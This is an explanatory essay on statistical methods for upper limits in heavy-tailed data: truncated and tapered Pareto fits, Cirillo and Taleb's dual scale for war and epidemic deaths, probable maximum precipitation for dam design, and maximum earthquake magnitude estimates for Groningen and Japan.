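The left side is the probability the untruncated curve gives to events above the cut-off. The first term on the right is the probability it gives to events above the record. Even without a cut-off, the probability above the largest of n events would be roughly 1/n, so only the remainder counts as evidence of a cut-off. If nothing remains, the method gives no finite cut-off.

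For 100 invented wars, the right side is 0.0035 − 0.01, which is negative, so the estimated tail has no cut-off. For 850 wars with the same record death toll, the right side is about 0.0024, and the estimated cut-off is about 180 million deaths, more than twice the record.

Beirlant and colleagues also offer a second test that uses the whole tail, whereas the test of Aban and colleagues depends heavily on the largest event. The analyst divides the threshold by the size of each event above it, raises each ratio to the power of Hill's alpha, and averages the results. The average is about one half if the tail is Pareto, and lower if a cut-off has visibly bent the tail. Beirlant and colleagues call the second case *rough truncation*, and use *light truncation* for a cut-off that is too high to have a visible effect.

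Their truncated curve for earthquake deaths has a cut-off of around 400,000. They call the fit convincing, although the test of Aban and colleagues is only borderline significant when they apply it to a small number of the deadliest earthquakes. The estimate describes earthquakes between 1900 and 2011. Many cities in earthquake zones have far more than 400,000 inhabitants, so the figure is not a limit on how many people an earthquake could kill.

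For forest fires, the result can depend heavily on the data set. Beirlant and colleagues find that the truncated model fits much better than the unlimited one for 2,296 wildfires in Alberta between 1998 and 2013. For 2,627 fires larger than 100 hectares in Portugal between 1990 and 2003, neither test rejects an ordinary Pareto tail.

Albrecher and Beirlant apply the method to annual flood losses in Germany from 1980 to 2013, measured as a percentage of the total value of the country's buildings. The plot starts to bend at the 15 largest losses, and the estimated cut-off is 0.28%. By definition, losses cannot exceed 100%, a limit about 350 times the estimate. An insurer who used the estimated cut-off would assign zero probability to a year in which floods destroyed one building in 300.

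### Truncating a generalised Pareto distribution

The Pareto methods fail when the tail is lighter than a power law. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Reynkens (2018), in *Fitting tails affected by truncation*, extend them to the generalised Pareto distribution. Let G(x) be the GPD's probability that an event exceeds the threshold u by more than x, given that it exceeds u at all. With a cut-off at T, this becomes:

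P(X − u > x, given X > u) = [G(x) − G(T − u)] / [1 − G(T − u)]

The subtraction and rescaling are the same as in the truncated Pareto formula, and the method covers any xi above −0.5. The analyst first sets T to the record and finds the xi and sigma that maximise the likelihood. She then estimates the odds of the removed probability and uses them to estimate a cut-off, which may lie above the record. The same test applies, with p equal to e^(−m), where m is the number of the k events above the threshold that would be expected to exceed the record under the fitted GPD.

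Simulations suggest that the test needs a lot of data. Beirlant and colleagues drew samples of 500 from several distributions, each cut off at its 99th percentile. For the exponential, the lognormal and a GPD with a xi of −0.2, the average p-value was above 5% or only just below it, even with many observations in the tail, though most individual samples led to a rejection. Without truncation, the average p-value stayed well above 5%, as it should.

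One of the real data sets that Beirlant and colleagues use records the sizes of diamonds from a mine. The process that separates diamonds from rock can miss large stones, which end up on the waste dump. The cut-off therefore comes from the recovery process, not from a limit on the size of diamonds, and the mine's owner may want to know whether searching the dump for the missing stones would pay. The fitted tail has a xi of around 0.5, equivalent to an alpha of 2, and the probability removed by truncation has odds of about 0.02. The test detects truncation once the tail contains at least 110 stones. Beirlant and colleagues reconstruct the distribution before truncation and estimate that 1% of the stones would have been larger than 120 carats.

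### The cut-off hidden in a negative shape parameter

An analyst can also end up with a cut-off without choosing one. If the estimated xi of an ordinary GPD is negative, the distribution ends at u + sigma / |xi|, and every larger event has a probability of exactly zero. If she reports only the probability of a flood beyond that point, readers may take the zero for a finding about floods, when it results from the negative estimate of xi.

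The truncation test does not detect this kind of limit. A GPD with a xi of −0.2 and a sigma of 1 ends at 5 above its threshold. When Beirlant and colleagues simulated data from it without any further truncation, the average p-value was well above 5%. The test compares the data with a GPD, and the end point is already part of the GPD, so a high p-value does not rule out a finite end.

The density of a GPD with a xi of −0.2 falls smoothly to zero at the end point, while a truncated distribution still has some density where it stops. Above a threshold close enough to the cut-off, the density of a truncated tail is almost flat, which corresponds to a xi of −1. An ordinary GPD fitted to truncated data therefore gives estimates of xi that move towards −1 as the analyst raises the threshold. Maximum likelihood fails when xi is below −1 because the likelihood can become infinite, as *Analytical Conjugate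 Priors for Subclasses of Generalized Pareto Distributions* (2023) points out.

Small errors in xi can move the end point a long way. *Testing approximate normality of an estimator using the estimated MSE and bias* (2012) fits a GPD to the 150 largest of 1,258 returns on the S&P 500 share index. The estimate of xi is 0.19, with a standard error of about 0.09 and a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.37. Suppose a hydrologist has a similar number of floods above a threshold of 4 metres and estimates sigma at 0.5 metres and xi at −0.2, also with a standard error of 0.09. The table shows how the end point changes if xi is wrong by one or more standard errors and sigma stays the same.

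| xi | Difference from the estimate | End point | Share of floods above 4 metres that exceed 7 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.29 | 1 standard error lower | 5.7 metres | 0 |
| −0.20 | none | 6.5 metres | 0 |
| −0.11 | 1 standard error higher | 8.5 metres | 1 in 18,000 |
| −0.02 | 2 standard errors higher | 29 metres | 1 in 600 |
| 0.07 | 3 standard errors higher | none | 1 in 150 |

Under the best estimate of xi, a 7-metre flood is impossible. If xi is two standard errors higher, a town that has ten floods above 4 metres in a century should expect one above 7 metres about every 6,000 years. In a real fit, a higher xi usually comes with a lower sigma, which offsets part of the change, but the distribution still has no end point once xi reaches zero.

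The uncertainty is also lopsided, because the end point cannot lie below the largest observed event but can lie any distance above it. *An R Package for Modelling Excess Lifetimes* (2023) estimates the maximum human lifespan at about 128 years, but the upper confidence limit is so far beyond any recorded age that the data barely limit how high the maximum could be. A symmetric interval, the estimate plus or minus a margin, would hide this, so the package uses a *profile likelihood* instead. The analyst refits the rest of the model for each possible end point and keeps every end point whose fit is not much worse than the best. When xi is close to zero, arbitrarily high end points may fit well enough to be kept, and the interval then has no upper limit.

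Some methods assume from the start that the distribution has a finite endpoint. *A general estimator for the right endpoint* (2014), which examines the ages of women who lived past 110, describes earlier lifespan studies that assumed both a finite endpoint and a xi between −0.5 and 0. Either assumption implies that a limit exists, so an analyst who starts with one can use her data only to help locate that limit.

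### What a bend in the tail shows

A small p-value in a test for truncation shows that the data bend away from the fitted tail within the observed range. Aban and colleagues warn that rejecting a Pareto tail does not establish that a truncated one fits, so they tell analysts to check the plot too. Data from a tapered tail, or from a lighter tail with no upper limit, can bend in the same direction.

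The bend may also come from how the data were collected. In the Mississippi measurements, sediment may have blocked the channels through which water flowed fastest, which would be a real limit. But the instrument also averages over a small region of ground, which would hide the highest values even if they existed. Beirlant and colleagues give a similar reason for the bend in 426 peak flows on the Molenbeek, a Belgian river. The river floods at high flow, which can truncate the measurements.

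Sometimes the largest events are missing from the data. Zou, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017), in *Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values*, simulated 1,000 Pareto observations with an alpha of 0.5 and deleted the largest 100. If an analyst fits the tail to the 100 largest that remain, their formula implies an average H of about 0.61, and so an apparent alpha of about 1.6, which would make a tail with an infinite mean look like one with a finite mean. The estimates also change steadily as the analyst includes more observations, whereas with complete data they settle around one value. Zou and colleagues use the shape of this drift to estimate how many observations are missing. They found a similar drift in the follower counts of 76 million users of the social network Google+, so the data may have left out some of the most popular accounts. They also list earthquakes, forest fires and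 floods among the events whose extremes may be missing because the data are hard to collect.

How the analyst should extrapolate depends on whether the limit is in the world or in the records. Aban and colleagues work through the choice using 5,216 days of rain or snow at Tombstone, Arizona, between 1893 and 2001. They estimate the daily amount exceeded on one in 1,000 of these days, or about once every 20 years. The truncated curve gives 65.5 millimetres and the ordinary Pareto curve gives 71.4. If some mechanism has cut off an underlying power law and the analyst wants the original tail, she should keep the lower alpha from the truncated fit and remove the cut-off, which gives 92.8 millimetres. If that estimate were right, the 108-year record should contain about five days with more than 92.8 millimetres. The wettest day on record had 76.2, so she needs a reason to believe that the gauge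 missed the wetter days.

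## Tapers, bounded scales and uncertain cut-offs

A sharp cut-off at 80 million deaths allows for a war that kills 79 million people but rules out one that kills 81 million. An analyst who finds this implausible can make the tail taper off gradually, fit it on a transformed scale where the true limit becomes infinite, or average over several possible cut-offs. All three methods still require an assumption about wars larger than any on record.

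### The tapered Pareto

A tapered Pareto distribution multiplies the ordinary Pareto exceedance probability by an exponential factor:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^alpha × exp((m − x)/corner), for any x at or above m

The *corner* is the size around which the curve bends away from the power law. For events much smaller than the corner, the extra factor is close to 1. Each increase in x equal to the corner divides the factor by e, or about 2.7.

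Seismologists use this curve for earthquakes. *Earthquake Size Distribution* (2009) fits it to shallow earthquakes worldwide between 1977 and 2008, and *Dragon-kings* (2012) explains why the distribution must bend. If a power law with alpha below 1 held at all sizes, the mean energy of an earthquake would be infinite, and the average rate of energy release would grow with the length of the record. With alpha at 0.5, the rate would double whenever the record doubled in length. This is physically impossible, so the true distribution must fall below the power law somewhere, but the argument does not show where.

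The corner's location matters a great deal for the invented wars, which kill at least 1,000 people and have an alpha of 0.5. With the corner at the record of 80 million deaths, the taper multiplies the probability of a war above 8 billion by exp(−100), or about 4 in 10^44. For wars above 800 million, ten times the record, the probability drops from 1 in 894 to about 1 in 20 million. A taper set at the record is therefore as drastic as a cut-off for wars far beyond it. With the corner at 8 billion, the taper multiplies the probability of a war above 8 billion by 0.37, which leaves a 1 in 7,700 chance that a war kills more people than are alive.

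The taper gives more weight than truncation to wars just above the record. With the corner at 80 million deaths, the tapered distribution has a mean of about 500,000 deaths per war, compared with 283,000 for truncation at the same point. Wars with billions of deaths contribute essentially nothing to either figure.

The formula also describes death tolls capped at random limits. Suppose each war has its own limit, equal to m plus an exponentially distributed amount whose average is the corner. The war's death toll is the smaller of this limit and a number drawn from the Pareto distribution. The toll exceeds x only if both numbers do, and multiplying the probabilities that each exceeds x gives the tapered Pareto. An analyst who uses it for wars assumes, in effect, that something stops each war at a random point, and that the chance of this happening within the next million deaths is the same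 however many people the war has already killed.

Estimating the corner is as hard as estimating a cut-off. *Estimation of the upper cutoff parameter for the tapered Pareto distribution* finds that maximum likelihood estimates are substantially biased. For earthquakes, *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution* (2019) instead derives the range in which the largest of N earthquakes should fall for each possible corner, and rejects a corner only if the largest observed earthquake is outside its range. In a hypothetical case where the largest has magnitude 9.3, the 95% interval for the corner runs from 8.8 to 9.4, an eightfold range in seismic moment, the measure of size on which the magnitude scale is based. If the exponential factor applies to the density instead of the exceedance probability, the interval runs from 8.9 to 9.8, a 22-fold range.

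For 100 invented wars with a record of 80 million deaths, the same procedure accepts every corner above about 30 million, with no upper limit. Real catalogues of natural hazards often have this problem. *Undersampling power-law size distributions* (Geist and Parsons, 2014) reports that a pure Pareto tail cannot be statistically ruled out using such catalogues, and that estimates of the corner are often unstable over time. Large data sets may not help much, because the pure and tapered Pareto curves differ markedly only where there are few events or none, as *Comparison of Pareto and tapered Pareto distributions for environmental phenomena* (2012) points out.

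*Characterization of the frequency of extreme events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution* adds that the fitted corner for earthquakes depends heavily on the smallest earthquake included, and that the taper can distort the estimated exponent. If the tapered formula were exactly right, raising the minimum would not systematically change the estimates, because events above the higher minimum would follow the same formula with the same alpha and corner. A fitted corner that keeps changing as the minimum rises therefore suggests that the real tail falls off differently from the tapered formula.

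### Cirillo and Taleb's dual scale

A tapered tail has no maximum, so it cannot represent a firm limit such as world population. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, start from that limit. A war's death toll Y lies between some minimum L and world population H, so its mean has to be finite, yet a Pareto tail fitted to past wars implies an infinite one. They resolve the conflict by transforming each death toll before fitting:

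Z = L − H × log((H − Y)/(H − L))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and Z is the *dual* variable. With L at 1,000 and H at 8 billion, the two scales compare as follows:

| Deaths (Y) | Dual value (Z) |
|---|---|
| 80 million | 80.4 million |
| 800 million | 843 million |
| 4 billion | 5.5 billion |
| 7.2 billion | 18.4 billion |
| 7.92 billion | 36.8 billion |
| 8 billion | infinity |

The analyst fits a GPD to the dual values, which have no upper limit, and then converts the fitted distribution back into deaths. Cirillo and Taleb call the resulting mean the *shadow mean*, because it is not directly visible in the data.

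They apply the method to 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. They scale the death tolls to the 2015 population of 7.2 billion, so a war that killed 1% of humanity counts as 72 million deaths. Above a threshold of 145,000 deaths, the estimate of xi is 1.59 (an alpha of about 0.63) with or without the transformation. The transformation barely changes the estimate because no conflict on the list killed more than 19% of humanity, so it matters only for the extrapolation.

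The shadow mean for conflicts above the threshold is 36.9 million deaths, about twice the sample mean of 17.7 million. The ratio of the shadow mean to the sample mean falls from 2.9 with a threshold of 50,000 to 1.85 with a threshold of 1 million. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), which returns to the analysis, says the true mean is probably at least three times the sample mean. Raising the upper limit H increases the shadow mean slowly, to 40.4 million when H is 9 billion. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that relying on the sample mean leads to badly underestimating the severity of war.

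Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, apply the same method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC. They estimate xi at 1.62, or an alpha of about 0.62, but only 25 epidemics exceed the threshold of 200,000 deaths. The standard error is 0.52, so a tail with a finite mean (xi below 1) lies within two standard errors of the estimate. Above the threshold, the shadow mean is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a sample mean of 13.9 million. For all 72 epidemics, the method raises the mean from 4.9 million to 7 million.

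Epidemics may not have a Pareto tail at all. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Corral (2020) fits the same data with a lognormal distribution, whose tail is lighter than any Pareto tail. A Pareto curve describes the 21 deadliest epidemics adequately, but the lognormal fits significantly better once the smaller ones are included. The estimate of alpha is 0.34 at a threshold of about 33,000 deaths and keeps rising as the threshold rises. It would be stable if the tail were truly Pareto, and it shows the same rise in data that Corral simulated from the lognormal.

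The lognormal always has a finite mean, but Corral's fitted parameters imply an implausible one of about 25 million deaths per epidemic. That is five times the sample mean, and more than half of it comes from epidemics with death tolls larger than the world's population. Even with this lighter tail, the analyst still has to decide how to handle impossible outcomes.

### What happens to the impossible wars

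On the dual scale, the death of all 8 billion people corresponds to an infinite Z. No fitted distribution gives any probability to an infinite value, so the method gives a war that kills everyone a probability of exactly zero, whatever the record contains. That zero is therefore not evidence that humanity would survive every war.

The same curve gives near-total destruction a surprisingly high probability. For the invented wars, the dual method puts the probability of a war that kills more than 90% of humanity at 1 in 4,300, and more than 99% at 1 in 6,100. It still puts a probability of about 1 in 13,500 on fewer than one person surviving, which an analyst who rounded to whole people would count as extinction.

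Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, traces this to the probability density, which rises to infinity as deaths approach H. Under the dual method, a hypothetical war is five times as likely to kill between 90% and 100% of humanity as between 80% and 90%. Corral calls this "unphysical" because nothing known about epidemics suggests that those that kill most of humanity tend to kill nearly everyone.

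The original Pareto fit puts 0.035% of its probability, or one war in 2,828, above 8 billion deaths. The methods differ in where they move it:

- Truncation spreads it over all the possible wars in proportion to their probability, so half of it goes to wars with fewer than about 4,000 deaths.
- Capping puts all of it on exactly 8 billion.
- The dual method puts all of it between 5.06 billion and 8 billion, and shifts smaller wars down slightly to make room.

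The table compares the results, with a taper whose corner is at 8 billion for reference.

| Method | More than 7.2 billion deaths | Exactly 8 billion | More than 8 billion | Mean deaths per war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 1 in 52,000 | 0 | 0 | 2.83 million |
| Taper | 1 in 6,600 | 0 | 1 in 7,700 | 5.01 million |
| Dual method | 1 in 4,300 | 0 | 0 | 5.01 million |
| Capping | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 2,828 | 0 | 5.66 million |

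When the corner equals H, the taper and the dual method have almost the same mean because the integrals that define it are nearly identical, even though the curves differ near the limit.

These figures contradict a claim that Taleb and Cirillo make for their method in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015). They object to truncation because the density drops abruptly to zero at the cut-off, and they say that truncation therefore gives a higher mean than their own smooth transformation, the dual method, especially when alpha is below 1. Corral finds the reverse for epidemics above 200,000 deaths. With a limit of 8 billion and the published tail exponent, he gets a mean of 18.3 million from truncation, 26.5 million from the dual method and 29.9 million from capping. (He uses a straight Pareto tail above 200,000, so his dual figure is not directly comparable with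 the published 20.1 million.) The dual method gives a mean close to that from capping because it puts nearly as much probability near the limit.

The formula for the transformation is a choice. Corral tries a family of similar formulas, all of which leave small epidemics almost unchanged and map H to infinity, and gets means between 3.9 million and 20.7 million. He sees no justification for preferring the published formula.

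The data can't settle the choice between the dual, truncated and capped distributions either, because the three hardly differ below a billion deaths, and a sample of 72 epidemics has only about a 1% chance of including one above that. Corral concludes that calculating the mean is pointless, because the answer reflects the model rather than the data, and that risk assessors should use other measures. One candidate is the probability of an epidemic with more than 10 million deaths, which is nearly the same under all three models.

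The choice between truncation and capping depends on what the analyst thinks the impossible part of the fit represents. If she believes that a process strong enough to kill 20 billion people would kill all 8 billion who exist, she should cap. Truncation makes more sense if she thinks the Pareto curve stops applying before that point. Corral leans towards a more gradual version of the second view. In many physical systems, the largest events grow more slowly than the system, and he expects epidemics likewise fail to reach the whole population. World population would then be a poor upper limit, and a taper that starts well below it would be more realistic. Researchers would need to know where the victims of each epidemic lived to find out where the taper starts, and the data do not include this.

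### Averaging over cut-offs

An analyst who cannot decide on one cut-off can give each candidate a probability. She truncates the distribution at each candidate in turn, then averages the truncated distributions using those probabilities as weights. Suppose she gives 90% to a cut-off at 80 million deaths and 10% to one at 8 billion:

mean = 0.9 × 283,000 + 0.1 × 2.83 million ≈ 537,000 deaths per war

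The higher cut-off, which she considers unlikely, accounts for 53% of the mean and all of the probability of a war above 80 million deaths. That probability is now 1 in 3,142 instead of zero. If she gives the higher cut-off a probability of only 1%, the mean is about 308,000.

She has to average the distributions rather than the cut-offs. The weighted average of the cut-offs is 872 million deaths. Truncating there gives a mean of 934,000, which is far too high, and gives zero probability to any larger war, although she thinks there is a 10% chance that such wars are possible.

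Spreading the weights over all cut-offs between 80 million and 8 billion, with equal weight for each doubling, gives a mean of about 1.1 million deaths and makes the exceedance probability fall gradually to zero at 8 billion instead of dropping suddenly. The curve resembles a taper, but a taper has a separate random limit for each war, while here a single unknown limit applies to all of them. A war with a billion deaths would therefore show that the limit is at least a billion, and the analyst would raise her estimates for later wars.

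If none of the next 100 wars kills more than 80 million people, Bayes's theorem lowers the 10% weight on the higher cut-off to only about 7.5%. A single war that killed more than that would raise the weight to 100%. An analyst who had given the higher cut-off no weight could not make that revision.

Averaging over candidate cut-offs still gives zero probability to wars above the highest candidate, so the analyst should be sure that no war could exceed it. The analyst also chooses the weights, and when alpha is below 1 the mean depends heavily on them. For natural hazards, knowledge of the physical process can help to set the weights. Geist and Parsons prefer probabilistic assessments to fixed worst cases drawn from the historical record, and would include in those assessments theoretical limits on the size of the source and on how its effects weaken with distance.

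## Upper limits in rainfall and earthquake engineering

For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed high-hazard dams and nuclear power plants to withstand a flood from the heaviest rainfall they considered physically possible. Earthquake hazard models give zero probability to magnitudes above a chosen maximum. Both limits are based on physical arguments, but their values have come largely from past events, and later events have exceeded some of those values.

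### How engineers estimate the largest possible rainfall

The rainfall limit is called the *Probable Maximum Precipitation* (PMP). The official American definition is the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given duration, storm area, location and time of year. Engineers convert the PMP into a flood and size a dam's spillway to let that flood pass.

The idea of a probable maximum precipitation grew out of a flood in March 1913 that killed more than 600 people in Ohio, Indiana and other states, according to *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a review by the US National Academies. Federal agencies standardised the method in the 1940s. An early name for the limit, "maximum possible precipitation", implied that a structure built for it had no risk of failure. Salas, Anderson and Papalexiou write in *PMP and Climate Variability and Change* that engineers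 abandoned that name as they collected more data on extreme storms.

An estimate starts with a catalogue of extreme storms. Few of these storms passed over a rain gauge, so investigators went out afterwards and measured the water in containers that had been left outside. The record rainfall for 4.5 hours, 780 millimetres near Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942, comes from water collected in a mason jar.

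The next step is *transposition*, in which a meteorologist decides where else each storm could have happened and moves it there on the map. This supplements short local records with storms from a wider region, on the assumption that they could equally well have struck the new site. The federal estimates allow the Smethport storm to be moved anywhere in a band of about 1,000 miles from northern Alabama to central New York, but not east of the Appalachian crest. Several eastern states have since commissioned studies that restrict where such storms can be moved, and their estimates are 20% to 60% lower than the federal ones.

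Finally, *moisture maximisation* scales the storm up to the wettest air that the site could supply. Meteorologists write the rainfall P as a product:

P = E × q × w × D

Here q is the moisture in the air, w is the speed at which the air rises, D is the duration, and E is the share of the moisture that falls as rain. When the method was developed, nobody could measure w directly. Meteorologists therefore assumed that at least one storm in the catalogue had come close to the highest possible E × w, and they changed only the moisture:

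PMP = observed rainfall × (maximum moisture / moisture in the storm)

Suppose a storm dropped 500 millimetres of rain from air that held 50 millimetres of water, and the most the air at that site could hold is 65. Analysts multiply the rainfall by the ratio of 65 to 50, which is 1.3, and estimate a maximum rainfall of 650 millimetres. If the air could hold 80 millimetres, the ratio would be 1.6, but in practice analysts allow no more than 1.5. The National Academies found no clear justification for that limit.

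The analyst repeats this for every storm that could reach the site, adjusts for mountains, and traditionally draws a smooth curve over the largest results. Much of the final number comes from the historical record rather than from a physical limit. The wind term is the strongest among the catalogued storms, and the "maximum" moisture is often the level that the site reaches once in 100 years, so wetter air is possible.

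### What the National Academies found

The committee that wrote the 2024 report concluded that neither physics nor statistics had produced a compelling case for an upper bound on rainfall. It left open whether a bound exists, but found that the available evidence does not support assuming one. Dan Cooley, a statistician on the committee, said in *Expert Panel Recommends Major Update for Key Rainfall Metric* (Leslie, 2024) that a maximum seems intuitive because there is only so much water on the planet. That limit is certainly real, as world population is for war deaths, but it is too high to help engineers design a spillway.

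Storms have exceeded PMP estimates. When an extreme storm occurs, meteorologists can add it to the catalogue and revise the estimates. Rainfall in Montana in June 1964, which caused two dam failures and 19 deaths, now sets the PMP for much of the Rocky Mountain region. In this respect, a PMP estimate resembles a cut-off set at the record maximum plus a margin.

The committee also questioned the size of the margin. Moisture maximisation assumes that extra moisture does not change how fast the air rises, so 30% more moisture gives 30% more rain. But extra moisture can strengthen a storm's updraft. Recent research on one-hour extremes suggests that rainfall grows 1.5 to 2 times as fast as moisture, in which case 30% more moisture would bring 45% to 60% more rain.

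No one can attach a proper confidence interval to an estimate of probable maximum precipitation (PMP). The storm catalogue is not a random sample, because investigators mostly studied storms that had killed people or destroyed property, and they studied more storms while the government was building dams. Flood records indicate that many comparable storms are missing from the catalogue. A single storm usually determines the estimate for a site, and moving the boundary of the region where that storm is allowed to occur can change the estimate more than any other choice in the method.

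The limit on rainfall also changes as the climate warms, because it depends on how much moisture the air can hold, which rises by about 7% for each degree Celsius. The committee suggests multiplying existing estimates by (1 + a)^ΔT, where ΔT is the warming in degrees and a is the increase per degree. With a at 7%, two degrees of warming would raise a PMP of 650 millimetres to about 744.

### From a bound to a very low probability

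If storms can exceed the PMP, the annual probability that one will is above zero. Analysts have estimated this probability by pooling rain gauge data across a region, fitting a distribution, and finding where the PMP falls on the curve. The National Academies give a rough range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. These figures come mostly from large river basins in the western United States and are extrapolated from records of ten to a few hundred years. For Whittier Narrows Dam in California, the mean estimate is about 1 in 21,000, with an uncertainty of nearly three orders of magnitude.

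The two ends of the range have very different consequences. The United States has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, meaning dams whose failure would probably kill people. If each faced a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a flood that destroyed it, the expected number of failures would be:

16,000 × 1/10,000 = 1.6 per year

The committee rounds this to two dams a year and says that society would probably find it unacceptable. At 1 in 10 million, the same calculation gives one failure in about 625 years. A single dam's owner might never notice the difference and could easily mistake the higher probability for safety, because it gives her only a 0.5% chance of a failure over 50 years.

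The report therefore proposes redefining PMP as the depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a specified climate period. The committee leaves the exact probability to federal and state agencies. Under federal guidelines on dam risk, the acceptable chance of failure depends on how many people a failure would kill, so no single probability suits every dam.

The change follows earlier practice. Australian guidance has given PMP estimates an exceedance probability since 1987, and several American dam agencies already combine rainfall probabilities with the consequences of failure. A National Academies committee criticised the method in 1994 but recommended no immediate overhaul, partly because it saw no clearly better alternative. The 2024 committee expects a better alternative within a decade, from climate models fine enough to simulate individual storms.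 Researchers would run these models many times and estimate rare rainfall depths from far more simulated years than any gauge has recorded. The estimates would depend on how well the models reproduce storms at least as extreme as the worst in the record.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and climate agency, has begun this work. Congress has required new national estimates by 2030. James Smith, who chaired the committee, told Leslie that these will have to be interim values, not based wholly on models. Mahoney (2026), the head of NOAA's project, reports in *Project Updates* that a library of digitised storms held 40 events by October 2026, and that the first long simulations should finish in early to mid 2027. A planned working group includes a subcommittee on the definition. The project's main funding was due to end in September 2026, and at the end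 of 2025 Mahoney did not know what would replace it.

Regulators across the country still rely largely on estimates that NOAA's *Learning from the past* describes as decades old. Sixteen states have commissioned updates. The federal regulator of hydroelectric dams generally accepts these, while the Army Corps of Engineers uses the old federal reports or studies of individual sites. The nuclear regulator is also looking at probabilities. In March 2026 it published Holman, Verdin and Keeney's *Research to Develop Guidance on Extreme Precipitation Frequency Estimates in Orographic Regions*, on how often extreme rain falls in mountainous areas.

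### Why earthquake models need a maximum magnitude

Seismologists have a better physical argument for an upper limit. An earthquake's magnitude depends on the area of fault that slips, and faults have finite areas. However, estimating the limit for a particular region is difficult.

The starting point is the *Gutenberg-Richter law*, an empirical rule for how often earthquakes of different sizes occur:

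log10 N = a − b × M

N is the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M, a measures how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. If b is exactly 1, earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more are ten times as frequent as those of magnitude 7 or more. Each step in magnitude multiplies the energy by about 32, so the energy released has a Pareto tail with alpha equal to b/1.5, or about 0.67. Because alpha is below 1, the mean energy is infinite unless the tail ends or falls off faster at high energies.

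Many hazard models end it with a maximum magnitude T. If t is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue and beta is b multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10, the truncated law is:

P(M > x) = [e^(−beta × x) − e^(−beta × T)] / [e^(−beta × t) − e^(−beta × T)], for x between t and T

This is an exponential distribution truncated at T. A taper would also make the mean finite, but *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology* (Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues, 2017) rejects it as physically unrealistic because a tapered distribution has no upper limit.

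### The Groningen gas field

Beirlant and colleagues try to estimate T for the Groningen gas field in the Netherlands. Extraction compacts the sandstone that holds the gas, and uneven compaction near faults has caused earthquakes since 1986. The earthquakes are small by world standards, but they are shallow and have damaged many houses. The largest in the data, near Huizinge in August 2012, had a magnitude of 3.6.

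Estimates of the maximum have changed considerably, as the table shows. KNMI is the Dutch meteorological institute.

| Estimate | Maximum magnitude |
|---|---|
| KNMI, 1995 | 3.3 |
| KNMI, 1998 | 3.8 |
| KNMI, 2004 | 3.9 |
| Experts at a workshop, 2016 | 3.8 to 5.0 |
| Nine statistical estimators, 2017 | 3.61 to 3.80 |
| 90% upper confidence bounds, 2017 | 3.85 to 4.50 |

The Huizinge earthquake exceeded the first of these figures. The nine statistical estimators, including methods based on the truncated GPD, agree closely, but they all use the same 250 earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or more. Most of them also just add a small correction to the magnitude of the largest event, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

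Beirlant and colleagues tested the estimators on 5,000 simulated catalogues of the same size. When the true maximum was 4.5, all but one of the estimators were too low on average. The nominal 90% upper bounds also fell below the true maximum more than 10% of the time, and did so more often as the true maximum increased.

The experts' range extends higher partly because they could use information from outside the catalogue. Gas or oil extraction may have caused earthquakes of about magnitude 7 near Gazli in Uzbekistan. The experts found no evidence that extraction at Groningen could set off a large natural earthquake, but they believed that if it did, the magnitude could be at most 7.25. One way to find a physical limit is to calculate the largest magnitude from the size of the faults, but extraction often causes earthquakes in previously quiet places where nobody has mapped all the faults.

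These differences matter because magnitude is logarithmic. An earthquake of magnitude 5.0 releases about 70 times as much energy as one of 3.77, a typical figure from the better estimators. Raising the maximum magnitude from 3.77 to 5.0 multiplies the mean energy per earthquake by about five.

### Why a catalogue barely constrains the maximum

Holschneider, Zöller and Hainzl argued in 2011 that changing the estimator would not solve the problem. They showed that a confidence interval for T often has no upper end, because the catalogue is also compatible with there being no maximum.

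For Groningen the calculation follows the same idea as the test of Aban and colleagues. If magnitudes had no limit, the chance that none of n earthquakes would exceed the observed record is:

[1 − e^(−beta × (record − t))]^n

For the gas field, with the fitted beta, a record magnitude of 3.6, a minimum of 1.5 and 250 earthquakes, this comes to about 6%. An analyst calculating a 90% upper bound can therefore reject an unlimited distribution, and gets a maximum of 4.32. At 95%, she cannot reject it from the same data, and the bound is infinite.

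Bayesian methods do not remove the difficulty, because once T is well above the record, raising it further hardly changes the probability of the catalogue. With beta at 2.12, a limit of 5.0 makes the observed magnitudes only about 16% more probable than a limit of 7.25 does. The answer then depends largely on the analyst's prior probabilities. Equal prior weight on every maximum from 3.6 to 5.0 gives a probability of about 13% that the true maximum is above 4.5, and extending the range to 7.25 raises that probability to about 41%. If the range has no upper end, equal weights do not give a valid probability distribution.

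Zöller and Holschneider made the point more bluntly in the title of a 2016 paper, *The Earthquake History in a Fault Zone Tells Us Almost Nothing about m_max*. They prefer to estimate the largest earthquake expected in a stated period, which depends less on the unknown maximum. The following values show how changing the limit affects the estimate for the next 100 Groningen earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or more, with beta again at 2.12.

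| Maximum magnitude | Median size of the largest earthquake | Size it has a 10% chance of exceeding |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.74 | 4.28 |
| 5.0 | 3.81 | 4.52 |
| none | 3.85 | 4.73 |

The median barely changes, although the limit matters more for the rarer outcome. The catalogue therefore supports a near-term forecast much better than a maximum for all time. The forecast assumes that future earthquakes will follow the same law, and a change in gas production could invalidate that assumption.

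The argument applies only to evidence from catalogues. A geologist who has measured all the faults in a region may have good grounds for setting a maximum, and Holschneider and colleagues suggest physical models of particular faults as an alternative.

### The Tohoku earthquake

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake ruptured the boundary between two tectonic plates off the Tohoku coast of northeastern Japan. The tsunami left more than 18,000 people dead or missing. Japan's official forecast had divided this plate boundary into segments and assigned an expected magnitude to each. The largest was about 8.2, and an earthquake of that size releases roughly a sixteenth of the energy released in 2011.

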